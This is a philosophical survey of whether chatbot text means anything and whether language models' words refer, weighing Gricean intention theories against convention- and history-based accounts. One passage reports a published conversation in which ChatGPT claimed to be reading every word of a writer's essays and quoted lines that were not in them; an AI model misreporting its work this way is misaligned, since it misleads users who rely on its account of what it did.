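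Their thesis belongs to a long but contested tradition. Keiser (2020) explains in *Language without information exchange* that one part of Grice's programme is to say, in terms of mental states and actions, what makes a language the language of a particular population. Keiser thinks the project can succeed, but bases it on conventions for directing other people's attention rather than on acts such as informing or asking.

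Even if some version of it succeeds, it would explain why "coconut" means what it does in English through the intentions and actions of English speakers. To conclude that the word has no meaning when an octopus sends it down a cable, one would also have to show that each use of a word needs its own intention to have meaning.

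## Does a sentence need a speaker's intention in order to mean something?

Stone and Stojnić, writing in June 2026, present the dispute over chatbot text as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Chatbots write meaningful text.
2. A text is meaningful only if whoever or whatever produces it has communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

The claims concern sentence meaning. When the chatbot Claude writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the question is whether the sentence expresses something true about Madrid, not whether Claude means anything by it.

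Bender, Gebru and colleagues deny that chatbots' text is meaningful, and so do Hattiangadi and Schoubye in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Cappelen and Dever reject the claim that chatbots lack communicative intentions. Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbots, because of how developers train them, lack communicative intentions, but deny that text needs such intentions to be meaningful. They say the same about human speech, so we can test their view there, since what people say sometimes doesn't match what they intended.

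### The argument from ambiguity and context

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with an example in which Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The sentence is ambiguous because English has two words spelled "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sports equipment. Which meaning it has seems to depend on what Sita intends to tell people.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye then change the example to test whether hearers could settle the meaning of "bat" from the context. Sita sees a piece of sports equipment in the window, mistakes it for the animal and says the same sentence. Everyone else can see what it is, and they naturally take her to be talking about the equipment. If the most sensible interpretation decided what she said, her sentence would be true. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge it false, and they conclude that her intention settles what "bat" means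 here.

They allow one kind of exception. If Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, she can still report "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Her report gets its content from the earlier speaker's intention rather than her own.

Other sentences depend on context even though they contain no ambiguous word. Sita babysits Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall, and says "Malik is quite tall." The average for boys his age is 102 to 109 cm, so this is true if she is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if she is comparing him with people in general. Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses and either could own them. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the speaker's intention determines which reading is correct, so if a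 language model without intentions produces such a sentence, there is no fact about which reading is correct.

This doesn't yet cover words with only one meaning. To include them, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves. Conventions give them meaning, but conventions are arbitrary, and the same string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to determine which conventions apply to a particular utterance. They think the speaker's intention does this. In British English, "There is something in the boot" can be about a car's luggage space, while in Canadian English it is about footwear. Sita's intention determines which variety she is speaking.

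But she can't use words to mean whatever she likes. If she is talking to Canadians in Toronto, she cannot use this sentence to tell them about a car, because she has no reason to think they will understand it that way. So a speaker needs both an intention to express something and beliefs about what the words mean and how others will understand them.

### Implicit intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even a four-year-old can meet these conditions, because the intentions and beliefs can be *implicit*, meaning they show in behaviour even if the speaker can't put them into words. They define an implicit intention as a connection between an internal representation and what a person does. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. If the thought that leads her to speak contains the animal concept, she implicitly intends to talk about the animal. She doesn't need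 a concept of convention or of meaning.

This makes the condition easier to meet, but it is no longer Grice's. Grice's speaker wants the hearer to recognise an intention, whereas Sita's implicit intention is only that her thought leads to her words. It resembles what Piantadosi and Hill call semantic intent, where words come from an internal representation of their meaning. The account also includes beliefs about how an audience will take the words, which brings it somewhat closer to Grice's.

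The third of the incompatible claims then changes too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have implicit intentions mainly because they think nothing inside a model represents bats or represents the model's own output as language. That is a claim about intentionality, and evidence about a model's internal states could refute it. If it is wrong, a model might implicitly intend to write about the animal without wanting a reader to recognise anything.

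### Ersatz meaning

If what chatbots write is meaningless, it is puzzling that people learn so much from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that readers give the text an *ersatz meaning* by in effect pretending that a competent English speaker produced it with the usual intentions, and interpreting it accordingly.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think there is no fact about whether "bat" here means the animal or the sports equipment. The reader assumes it means the animal, since an answer about sports equipment would be irrelevant and obviously false. In their view, the reader should choose the interpretation they are likely to learn the most from, because there is no correct one. A reader who took the answer to be about cricket bats would learn nothing from it, but strictly speaking would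 not have misunderstood it.

Stone and Stojnić think that this makes it awkward to criticise chatbots. They discuss a conversation, published by the writer Amanda Guinzburg in June 2025, in which she asked ChatGPT to help choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. It told her that it was reading every word, and quoted lines that were not in the essays. The natural complaint is that what it wrote was false, but only something with content can be false. A critic who thinks the text is meaningless has to say instead that it would be false if taken as a person's words. Stone and Stojnić admit that such paraphrases are possible but find them cumbersome. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use one when they describe a chatbot's "hallucinations" as sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation. The inconvenience is a weak argument, since a theory can be correct even if it makes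 people choose their words carefully.

A more serious difficulty is that pretence alone can't explain why the beliefs readers form are so often true. Someone could pretend that the leaves in a teacup spell out directions to the station, but following the directions wouldn't get them there. A chatbot's directions often work, partly because developers trained it on text by people who used "station" to refer to stations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this explanation, since something can be informative without saying anything, as tree rings are. But if the text is reliable when people read it as English, and wouldn't be under most other interpretations, its history favours the English reading. The reader's choice of interpretation then isn't arbitrary, and it is less clear what a real meaning would add.

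### How people select words

Stone and Stojnić think a text can mean something even if its producer doesn't intend anything, because convention and the mechanism by which a system selects its words are enough for meaning. They count a text as meaningful if its words have the right history and are put together according to the conventions of the language and in a way that makes for coherent conversation.

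The American philosopher David Kaplan held that a speaker's intention determines which word the speaker has uttered. On his view, someone who intends to say "schedule" has said "schedule", however badly they pronounce it. Stojnić (2021), in *Just Words*, argues that psychologists' findings about speech don't fit this view.

According to those findings, a speaker first forms a message without words. A concept in the message then activates an entry in the speaker's *mental lexicon*, the store of words a person knows. Activation also spreads to related entries, so the concept of a dog activates "dog" strongly and "cat" weakly. The most active entry is selected, and further processes determine its grammatical form, its sounds and the movements needed to say it. The selected entry is usually for the word the speaker intended, but sometimes it is for a related word, and the speaker says "tennis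 bat" instead of "tennis racquet". In Stojnić's view, the speaker has then uttered "bat" despite intending to say "racquet", because the entry for "bat" was selected. Two people's entries are for the same word if both trace back, through a chain of people learning it from one another, to the same original coining.

This account explains Sita's mistake about the bat as well as Hattiangadi and Schoubye's does. Sita thought she was looking at an animal, so her concept of the animal activated the entry for the animal word, and she uttered that word. Her sentence is false on both accounts. The example shows that her hearers' most charitable interpretation doesn't determine what she said, but it doesn't show whether her intention or her selection of a word does. Showing that requires cases in which a speaker intends one meaning but selects a word with a different one.

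Slips of the tongue are such cases. Stone and Stojnić imagine someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family felidae but says "Rats belong to the family felidae." The sentence is false, and in a quiz the speaker would lose the point even if everybody could tell it was a slip. The word "rats" still meant rats, even though the speaker was thinking of cats.

The same can happen with words that depend on context. In another of Stone and Stojnić's examples, Dr X wants a nurse to give Mary her medicine at six o'clock. He thinks Mary is in Room 9 and his watch shows four, so he points at the room and says "She should receive her medication in two hours." But the watch stopped an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with another patient, Jane. The nurse therefore gives the medicine to Jane at seven, and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. If a sentence had to match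 the speaker's intention closely to mean anything, the doctor would have given no instructions.

### From people to chatbots

Stone and Stojnić hold that language models also pick up words from text in which the words already have a history, and select among them when they write. Whether a model's internal states distinguish the two words spelled "bat" is an empirical question. A model only needs to produce text that accords with the conventions of English. It doesn't need to take part in those conventions, which on the usual view would require it to coordinate intentionally with other speakers. Stone and Stojnić compare a language model to a chess program, whose outputs are chess moves even though it doesn't intend to follow the rules.

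The comparison supports them up to a point. A chess program can make a legal move without intending to. But its output counts as a move because people have the game of chess and use the program to play it. So meaning may still depend on people's intentions, even if it doesn't depend on the machine's.

The earlier and later versions of the account are also in some tension. In 2021 Stojnić wrote that parrots and recording devices do not utter words, partly because parrots have no human mental lexicon. Stone and Stojnić now accept as meaningful the output of an imaginary, "entirely mindless" program that finds relevant passages and stitches them together with simple rewording. If such a program produces English sentences, it is hard to see why a recording of a station announcement doesn't. The history of the words then seems to matter more than whether they were selected in anything like the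 way a human speaker selects them.

### A particular intention or any intention?

Slips of the tongue are good evidence against Kaplan. Wade Munroe had already argued in *Words on Psycholinguistics* (2016) that they conflict with any theory that requires a speaker to intend to utter the specific word they utter. But slips don't show that a speaker needs no intention at all. The person who said "rats" intended to answer the question in English. Dr X intended to pick out whoever was in Room 9 and to count two hours from the present. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who already hold that intentions work only within limits set by convention, can say that these intentions make the conventions of English apply, and that the conventions then determine what the sentence says.

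*Meaning without Gricean Intentions*, by Pavese and Radulescu, challenges even this position with a more elaborate example. A society has two castes, citizens and priests. Each has its own language, and the law forbids anyone to speak both. A citizen has secretly learned the priests' language in order to rob a monastery. As he tries to escape in the dark, he can't find the entrance to the underground. Somebody approaches, but he can't tell whether it is a priest or a citizen. One sequence of sounds means "Where is the access to the library?" in the priests' language and "In what direction is the chapel?" in his own, and both buildings are near the entrance. He makes the sounds, knowing that either answer will help him find it.

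Suppose the stranger is a priest. Pavese and Radulescu judge that the citizen has then asked where the access to the library is, and that he also meant this. But he didn't intend to ask about the library in particular, and he didn't want the priest to recognise his real intention, since that would have revealed that he knew both languages. So he meant something without having the intentions that Grice's first two clauses require. This challenges Grice's account of *speaker* meaning, which many people accept even if they doubt that intentions fix what sentences mean.

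The example is modelled on Bratman's video games, in which the player intentionally hits one of two targets without intending to hit that one in particular. Pavese and Radulescu think the citizen likewise asks one of the two questions without intending to ask that one in particular.

A defender of Grice could say that the citizen asked both questions, but then the citizen would have to want the stranger to recognise both intentions, which would give him away. This reply seems even worse if the sounds express two incompatible orders, such as to bring only champagne and to bring only water, because the speaker would then be contradicting himself. One could also say that the citizen asked nothing, but the priest answers him without having misunderstood him.

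Pavese and Radulescu find it more promising to let Grice's theory include *conditional* intentions. The citizen intends to ask about the library if the stranger is a priest, and about the chapel if the stranger is a citizen. The problem is that the priest takes him to have an unconditional intention to ask about the library, and he doesn't have one. The hearer would then only have to *attribute* an intention to the speaker, whereas Grice required the hearer to *recognise* one the speaker actually has. Pavese and Radulescu think they have shown only that speakers' intentions can be more complicated than Griceans suppose. They don't conclude that meaning has nothing to do with having an effect on an audience.

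Miller (2025), in *Words Without Intentions*, uses the example to argue against the idea that intentions determine which word a person utters. In Miller's version, each of the two questions is a single word, as it could be in some real languages with very complex words. The citizen intends to utter a word, but no particular one. But every word is some particular word, just as everything red is some particular shade of red, so something other than his intention must determine which word he utters.

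If that is right, it undermines Hattiangadi and Schoubye's step from ambiguous words to all words. They claimed that the speaker's intention settles which language's conventions apply, but the citizen deliberately leaves this open, and his question still belongs to one language or the other.

But the example is awkward for Stojnić too. Suppose the citizen's mind selected the entry from the priests' language, and the stranger turns out to be another citizen. On Stojnić's account, the speaker asked about the library, although the stranger heard a question about the chapel and answered it. What the speaker asked seems to depend on the listener's language, which neither the speaker's intention nor his selection of a word determines.

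The cunning citizen still has communicative intentions, since he wants the stranger to realise that he is asking for directions and to give them for that reason. Like the slips, the example shows that a speaker can say something without intending to say that particular thing. Showing that a speaker can say something without any communicative intention would require a case in which the speaker has none.

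A sentence spoken in sleep may mean something even though the speaker isn't trying to tell anyone anything. Suppose a sleeper says clearly, "The keys are in the fridge." If the keys are on the table, it is natural to say that the sentence was false. Stone and Stojnić can explain this, since the sleeper's mind selected English words and put them together. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a dreamed thought about keys led to the words, so there was an implicit intention after all. But this intention would have no audience, which would confirm that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require a contentful thought behind the words, not an intention to communicate.

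### Do context-dependent words remain a problem?

Even if "rats" means rats whatever the speaker intends, the conventions of English don't say whom "she" stands for. Stone and Stojnić argue that they say more about this than people think. Their evidence includes a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler:

> Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her.

People find this sentence odd. They hear it as a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". But the sentence has just mentioned a woman, Thatcher, and it would make sense for Bush to worship her. If hearers interpreted pronouns just by working out what the speaker probably intended, they would settle on Thatcher at once. Yet the sentence still sounds odd even if the speaker explains that they meant Thatcher.

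Stone and Stojnić explain this by a rule that when two clauses draw a parallel, an unstressed object pronoun in the second refers to whatever the object of the first refers to. Here that is Reagan, whom "her" can't refer to. If the speaker stresses "her", the sentence becomes acceptable but no longer draws the same parallel. Nothing about admiration or politics explains why the position of a word matters so much, so the rule looks like a convention of English.

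This shows that a speaker's intention isn't always *sufficient* to fix a pronoun's reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept that, since they already hold that Sita can't use "boot" as she likes in Toronto. It is harder to show that an intention is never *necessary*. Another of Stone and Stojnić's examples is "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him." If the second clause describes a result of the first, Liz poked Phil because he had tickled Stanley. If the two clauses are parallel, she poked Stanley. Stone and Stojnić say that the sentence has two underlying structures and that each determines whom "him" refers to. But something must still determine which structure a given utterance has, and the speaker's intention is an obvious candidate.

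Stone and Stojnić could answer, as they did for words, that an utterance has whichever structure the speaker's mind built. Whether a chatbot's processing treats the second clause as a result or as a parallel would then be an empirical question. If it does neither, the sentence is ambiguous and nothing settles which reading is correct. Their theory therefore still faces the problem of context, but as a problem about the model's internal processing rather than its intentions.

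The difficulty may also be smaller in practice than Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples suggest, because chatbots usually write in reply to someone. If a parent asks whether Malik is tall for a five-year-old and the chatbot replies that he is quite tall, the parent's question supplies the comparison. Hattiangadi and Schoubye set aside such cases, in which a model's sentence piggybacks on the user's prompt, but they include much of what chatbots write.

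A speaker can also communicate successfully without intending to convey one particular proposition. Pavese and Radulescu cite an example from the philosopher Ray Buchanan, in which a speaker says that "the bucket" is empty. If asked which bucket, the speaker might say the one in the backyard or the one next to the hot tub, but need not have had either description in mind.

Besides, a sentence can have meaning without having one definite meaning. Suppose nothing settles which kind of bat a chatbot's sentence "A bat is stuck in the window" is about. The sentence still has only two possible readings, and if nothing is in the window, it is false on both. The argument from ambiguity shows at most that some of a model's sentences are indeterminate between a few readings. To conclude that they have no meaning at all, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need their more general argument that no conventions apply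 without an intention.

### Putnam's ant

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to form a recognisable pattern. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's version, the trail spells Sita's sentence about the bat. Sita would read it automatically and think of either the animal or the sports equipment, but if asked, she would agree that the trail itself means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the same is true of a chatbot's output.

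Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine that ants at a picnic form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" just as Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same words. Luke has said something false, since Kurt Gödel proved this, but the ants haven't said anything, true or false.

Most writers agree that the ant's marks mean nothing, but they give different reasons. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say the ant had no suitable intention. Stone and Stojnić say no process selected any words, and they say the same about marks left by wind or waves. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that ants don't belong to a community that uses the name "Peano". All three explanations fit the example, so it can't show which is right.

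Some philosophers accept that marks made by accident can be words. Stojnić reports Cappelen's argument that if two inscriptions look exactly alike, it is bizarre to call only one of them a word, since a person could use the accidental one to convey the same message. But a person who pointed at the ant's trail to warn someone about a bat would supply the intention that the ant lacked.

How readers interpret a text can't fully explain its meaning either. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that whether a model's output has content about the world depends on one's theoretical framework. On some frameworks, it is enough that people take the text up and use it, while others require something more behind the text, such as an intention or a causal link. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, raise a difficulty for theories based on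 readers alone. A sentence that the wind has blown into the sand is just as easy to read as one that a person has written there, so these theories have trouble explaining why only the person's sentence means something.

Lederman and Mahowald also describe cases between the ant and a chatbot. Suppose a page falls out of a biography of Shakespeare and lands in a faulty photocopier, which copies it. Nobody intended to make the copy, but its words are still about Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald call this *derivative* meaning, because the copy gets its meaning from an original that somebody wrote.

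Next, imagine a program that copies single words at random from a large collection of text. Each word gets its meaning from the original, as on the photocopy. But if the program produced "Shakespeare was born in 1564", that would be a fluke, and Lederman and Mahowald judge that the words would not add up to a meaningful sentence. Now consider a program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564." This is false but meaningful, although perhaps nobody has ever thought it. The program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence, so it isn't a fluke that the words fit together.

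They think that modern language models resemble this last program because the models reliably write *intelligible* text, and do so because they learned from intelligible text. Being grammatical isn't enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical and makes no sense. Models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish, whereas the ant would have crawled the same path whatever people had written.

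Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies are meaningful. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* preserves what Carson intended her words to mean. But they deny that language models preserve meaning in this way. If a community's language had exactly the same sentences as English but with very different meanings, a model trained on its text would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English, and would write the same things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the model responds to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility.

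This objection would also imply that photocopies have no meaning. A photocopier would produce the same copy of *Silent Spring* if its words belonged to that other language, and the copy would then mean whatever the book meant in that language. A machine can evidently pass on meaning without detecting it, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept for photocopiers.

A better reason to treat the two differently is that a photocopied sentence has an author who meant it, whereas many of a chatbot's sentences are new. But the sentence about Obama is also new, and the program that produced it has no intentions. If that sentence is false rather than meaningless, then a sentence can mean something that nobody intended, as long as people's use of its words has already given them their meanings.

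## Can a model's words refer without an intention to refer?

Proper names are a good test of whether words keep their meaning when a machine produces them, because the main thing a name adds to a sentence is what it stands for. The relation between a word and what it stands for is called *reference*. If "Peano" in a chatbot's answer refers to the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, the answer is about him, and its truth depends on what he did. People can refer to someone they have never met and know almost nothing about, because other speakers have passed the name on to them. Whether a language model can take over names in the same way depends on what the receiver of a name has to contribute.

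### Kripke's chain of use

Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues against the older view that a name refers to whatever best fits the description a speaker associates with it. Koch uses an example inspired by the American philosopher Saul Kripke. Martha has lived for years on a remote Pacific island and has never heard of Barack Obama. A conspiracy theorist then tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. Martha can now repeat this to others or ask who Obama is, and she will be talking about Obama, even though her only belief about him is false.

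In Kripke's own picture, in *Naming and Necessity*, somebody first gives a thing its name, either in its presence, as when parents name a baby, or by describing it. Other people then pick up the name from those who already use it. Someone who once heard of the physicist Richard Feynman can refer to him because a chain of speakers leads back to him, even if they don't remember who mentioned him and can't tell him apart from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann.

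Kripke added the condition that people who learn a name from someone must intend to use it for whatever that person used it for. This is a *deferential intention*. In Kripke's example, someone without this intention hears the name "Napoleon" and decides that it would suit a pet aardvark. The owner got the name from people who used it for the emperor, but when the owner uses it, it refers to the aardvark. So a causal link to earlier uses isn't enough for reference to carry over.

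A deferential intention need not be communicative, since someone who writes about Feynman in a private diary can have one. It also differs from an intention to refer to a particular person. Suppose somebody sees Smith in the distance, mistakes him for Jones and says "Jones is raking the leaves." The speaker has Smith in mind, but the name "Jones" still refers to Jones. In Kripke's terms, the *speaker's reference* is to Smith and the *semantic reference* is to Jones. Most of the argument about language models concerns semantic reference.

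### Peano and the language model

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this picture to language models. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's retelling of their example, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She believes nothing else about him. When she repeats this to her teacher, she says something false. If she used "Peano" to refer to whoever fits her description, the name would refer to Kurt Gödel, who proved it, and her sentence would be true. So she has referred to Peano, and she could because she got the name from people who use it for him.

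A common objection is that language models receive only the forms of words, which don't determine what the words stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the training text consists of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use", and that these histories determine what the forms refer to. Like Lucy, a model can refer to Peano without knowing about his life, as long as it belongs to the community that uses his name.

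Mandelkern and Linzen don't think Kripke's deferential intention is a serious obstacle. If speakers need such an intention at all, it must be very slight, because many people could not put it into words. It would also have to be a general intention to take part in a linguistic community. They admit that they have no clear argument that models can have such an intention, but they see none against it.

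Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a general intention may settle which language someone is speaking but often can't settle what they are saying. This applies to names as well as words like "bat". "Tom Jones" is the name of a Welsh singer, an American lyricist and the hero of a novel, and a speaker who merely intends to speak English hasn't picked out any of them. The philosopher Fintan Mallory objects more directly that the causal chain from the training text to a chatbot's output "is not secured by intentional repetitions on the part of the machine".

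Mallory is right that the chain contains no such repetitions if models have no intentions. But the aardvark example doesn't show that the chain needs them. The aardvark's owner broke with the earlier use by deciding to give the name to something else, and a system without intentions has made no such decision. The example shows that a contrary intention can stop reference from carrying over, but it doesn't show what happens when there is no intention either way.

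### Can a model's design replace the intention?

Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, and asks exactly what Kripke's condition requires. It could require an intention to refer to a particular person, an intention to use the name as others do, or only the absence of an intention to use it differently. It could apply when a speaker first learns the name or each time they use it.

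Requiring speakers to intend to refer to a particular person is too demanding, because Kripke's point was that they need not know whom a name stands for. People also mostly use names automatically, without forming a new intention to follow earlier usage each time they say "Obama". Koch concludes that once someone has learned a name, it keeps its reference as long as they don't intend to change it. But learning a name takes more than starting to make the same sounds. Something has to connect the learner's future uses with other people's past ones, and in people a deferential intention makes that connection.

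Koch argues that a language model's design can take the place of a speaker's intention to keep a word's existing reference. Developers build a model to use words as the people who wrote its training text used them, and the model can't decide to do otherwise. Kripke required the intention to rule out cases like that of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, but building a system in which such cases don't occur also rules them out. Koch grants that someone could build a different system that departed from human usage on purpose.

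The claim that such cases don't occur needs a qualification. A user can tell a chatbot that "Napoleon" is the name of an aardvark and ask what to feed him, and in the reply "Napoleon" will refer to the aardvark. But the user started this new use, and the chatbot followed it. Koch allows for this by holding that a chatbot can also take over a name from a user's message.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), finds Koch's argument needlessly controversial. Green argues that a model learns words by building numerical representations of how they are distributed, which isn't how people appear to learn them. A model also can't do everything with words that people do, such as look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch replies, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, that models and people can continue the same practice by different means, and that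 a person who couldn't see, or who could never apologise or warn anyone, could still refer to people by name.

Green prefers to start from the British philosopher J. L. Austin's notion of a *phatic act*, roughly, uttering words as words of a language, with its grammar. A person can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb, and "mbwa" still refers to dogs. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green thinks their words keep their usual reference too. Koch objects that a phatic act also requires an intention. Someone who coughs and happens to make a sound like "go" has not said the word, however good their grammar is.

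This objection is hard to combine with Koch's own view. If a model's design can stand in for the intention to use a name as others do, it could presumably also stand in for the intention to produce words of English. Koch's better objection is that grammar alone can't connect a name with its bearer. If Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and there happens to be a person called that, he has not referred to that person, because nothing links his use of the name to them. Green's account therefore also needs a causal history, which language models usually have for the names they use.

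Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that they have one of the right kind. In Wheeler's view, training uses what people post online only as data about which words follow which, not as sentences about anything. Someone who counts how often "and" occurs in philosophy books also uses Kant's sentences as data, and the count doesn't depend on Kant having said anything with them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a model doesn't even receive whole words. It may process "Jackson" as "Ja", "ck" and "son", none of which is a name.

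Part of Wheeler's evidence is ChatGPT's description of how it works. This evidence is weak because such descriptions repeat what developers have published, as ChatGPT's replies to Wheeler also indicated. The comparison with counting is more serious, but it omits what training produces. Counting uses of "and" doesn't produce new ones, whereas training produces a system that writes "Peano" where people talking about Peano would have written it. Breaking words into pieces needn't prevent reference either. A fax machine turns a page into dots and sends them down a telephone line, and the names on the copy still refer to the same people as the names on the original.

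Koch's phrase "built to" covers both the developers' purpose and the process they set up. The argument depends on the developers' intentions if their purpose matters. If only the process matters, the argument relies solely on the fact that people's use of a name causes the model to use it in the same way.

Pepp (2025) argues in *Reference without intentions in large language models* that a model's words can refer without any intention on the model's part. In a talk, *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes two sources of meaning. On "subjectivist" theories, words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them, and on "consumerist" theories they get it from the language itself. Pepp thinks human language has meaning of both kinds, while a model's output has only the second. If the language alone can supply the meaning, then repeating a name mechanically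 is enough for it to refer. In Pepp's view, people who call a model's meaning an illusion have looked only for the meaning a speaker would add.

### Reference without deference

Kripke's theory also has trouble with human speakers. The philosopher Gareth Evans gave the example of "Madagascar", which was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo had the deferential intention, since he meant to follow local usage, but he misunderstood it and applied the name to the island it now refers to. A chain of deferential intentions therefore doesn't guarantee that reference stays the same.

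In 1973 Evans proposed that a name refers to the *dominant causal source* of the information speakers associate with it. Most of what people now believe about "Madagascar" comes, directly or through others, from dealings with the island. Evans's proposal differs from the older description theory because the information may be false. Lucy's one belief about Peano fits Gödel, but most of the information people associate with the name comes from Peano.

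Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), recommend removing whatever is peculiar to human beings from theories of reference such as Evans's. Evans took the information associated with a name to consist of beliefs, but a notebook or a computer can store information too. Koch suggests that for a language model this information would be data about which words surround the name. The name would then refer to the main source of what the writers of the training text believed about its bearer. This version needs no deferential intention, but it does require accepting that stored statistics can take the place of beliefs.

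Grindrod distinguishes the aboutness of words from the aboutness of mental states, which gives a more general reason not to look for intentions inside the model. *Linguistic* intentionality depends on an existing language, but an animal that sees a predator has *mental* intentionality without any language. Philosophers have separate theories of the two, and we need a theory of language to decide whether a model's text is meaningful.

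Grice could still be right to explain language by speakers' intentions. Grindrod adopts the philosopher Emma Borg's argument that intentions may explain how a linguistic convention begins without being required each time someone follows it. If so, the name "Peano" could refer to Peano because of what many people intended, and a particular use of the name could refer to him even if nobody intended anything by that use.

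In later work Evans described a *naming practice*, in which a community shares a body of information about the bearer of a name. *Producers* deal with the bearer directly and can recognise it, so they add new information, while *consumers* only take information from others. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we use it in the full sense. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers too. They can say a lot about the people they name and rephrase it on request. Even early models did well at sorting the names in a sentence into people, places and organisations.

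Evans required a speaker to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly because several people can share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement and needs something else to settle which Tom Jones a sentence is about. One candidate is the philosopher Eliot Michaelson's proposal that what happens after an utterance can help determine what it refers to. If a chatbot writes "Tom Jones was popular in Las Vegas" and goes on to discuss the singer's records, the first sentence was about the singer. This works for a long answer, but what the name refers to in a single sentence with no surrounding conversation may remain indeterminate.

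Grindrod's second theory comes from the American philosopher Ruth Millikan, who explains the meaning of words by their *function*, which is what has kept people using them. Speakers keep using a word because hearers respond to it in a certain way, and hearers keep responding that way because doing so benefits them. A statement's function is to give the hearer a true belief. It keeps this function even when it fails, just as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood. Millikan holds that a word's meaning on a given occasion depends on the history that led to its reproduction, not on any state of mind that accompanies it.

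The model's words belong to this history only if their function is part of the reason the model produces them. A word's function is not part of the reason an ant leaves word-shaped marks in the sand. Grindrod also excludes a program that picks each word from the previous word alone, since its statistics are too shallow to reflect why people use the words they do. A large model detects much subtler patterns, which exist because people use words for particular purposes. Grindrod concedes that a word's function explains a model's output less directly than it explains what a person says. On a theory that requires the speaker to respond to the hearer's current needs, this might not be the same kind of explanation.

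### Could someone else's intention do the work?

Those who think reference requires an intention can still look for one outside the model. The obvious candidates are the intentions of its designers, its users and the readers of its output.

Wheeler begins with the form letters that he and his son, both called Samuel, get from the Bank of America at a shared e-mail account. Each letter begins "Message for SAMUEL" and refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank has either in mind. When Wheeler filled in the bank's form, he meant himself by "Samuel". The bank's computer now sends the messages, and the bank's staff and customers intend the system to work this way.

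Nobody at OpenAI filled in a form for Peano, and Wheeler agrees that chatbots lack this kind of link, but he thinks their designers' general intention is enough. A properly working thermostat that displays 70.3°F states a truth because its makers designed it to state truths about the temperature. Likewise, developers designed ChatGPT to give true and relevant answers. An accidental duplicate of the model that nobody had designed or trained would not state truths, even if it produced the same text.

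As Lederman and Mahowald note, a very precise thermometer may show a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, and its maker's general intention still covers that reading. Developers' general intentions could likewise cover a chatbot's reply even though, as Stone and Stojnić point out, no engineer chose its particular phrases. But the thermometer's maker also chose the scale, which settled in advance what every possible reading would stand for. Chatbot developers have no such scale for names. They can intend only that the words mean what they mean in English. In that case the connection between "Peano" and Peano comes from English, and the developers' intention contributes very little.

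Lederman and Mahowald have another objection. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and a second team builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model could produce words that refer. They raise a similar objection about the people who rate a model's answers during post-training, since base models, which haven't been through post-training, also write text that appears meaningful.

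A user who asks who Peano was presumably intends the name in the reply to refer to Peano. But Lederman and Mahowald imagine a model that receives randomly generated prompts, one of which happens to be a sensible question. They judge that the words in the model's answer would refer just as they would if a person had asked. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would not share this judgment, so the example mainly shows where the two sides disagree.

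Cappelen and Dever proposed that what a text means depends on what someone could come to know by reading it. This correctly implies that words blown into the sand by the wind mean nothing, because nobody could learn anything from them. But Lederman and Mahowald describe a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and whose croak sounds like the English word "rain". People could learn about tomorrow's weather from the croak, but it is not an English word. A reader-based theory would have to explain why a chatbot is different from the frog, and the likely explanation is that the chatbot got its words from English speakers.

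In each of these proposals, a name that people already use refers mainly because of its history, but a name that a model has just invented has no history.

### Libraries and new names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes language models as a "cultural technology", like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have said. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of this view *bibliotechnism* and add that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. So any meaning or reference a model's words have is *derivative*, like that of the words on a photocopy. Their account of how new sentences can inherit meaning from old ones works as long as the words themselves are old.

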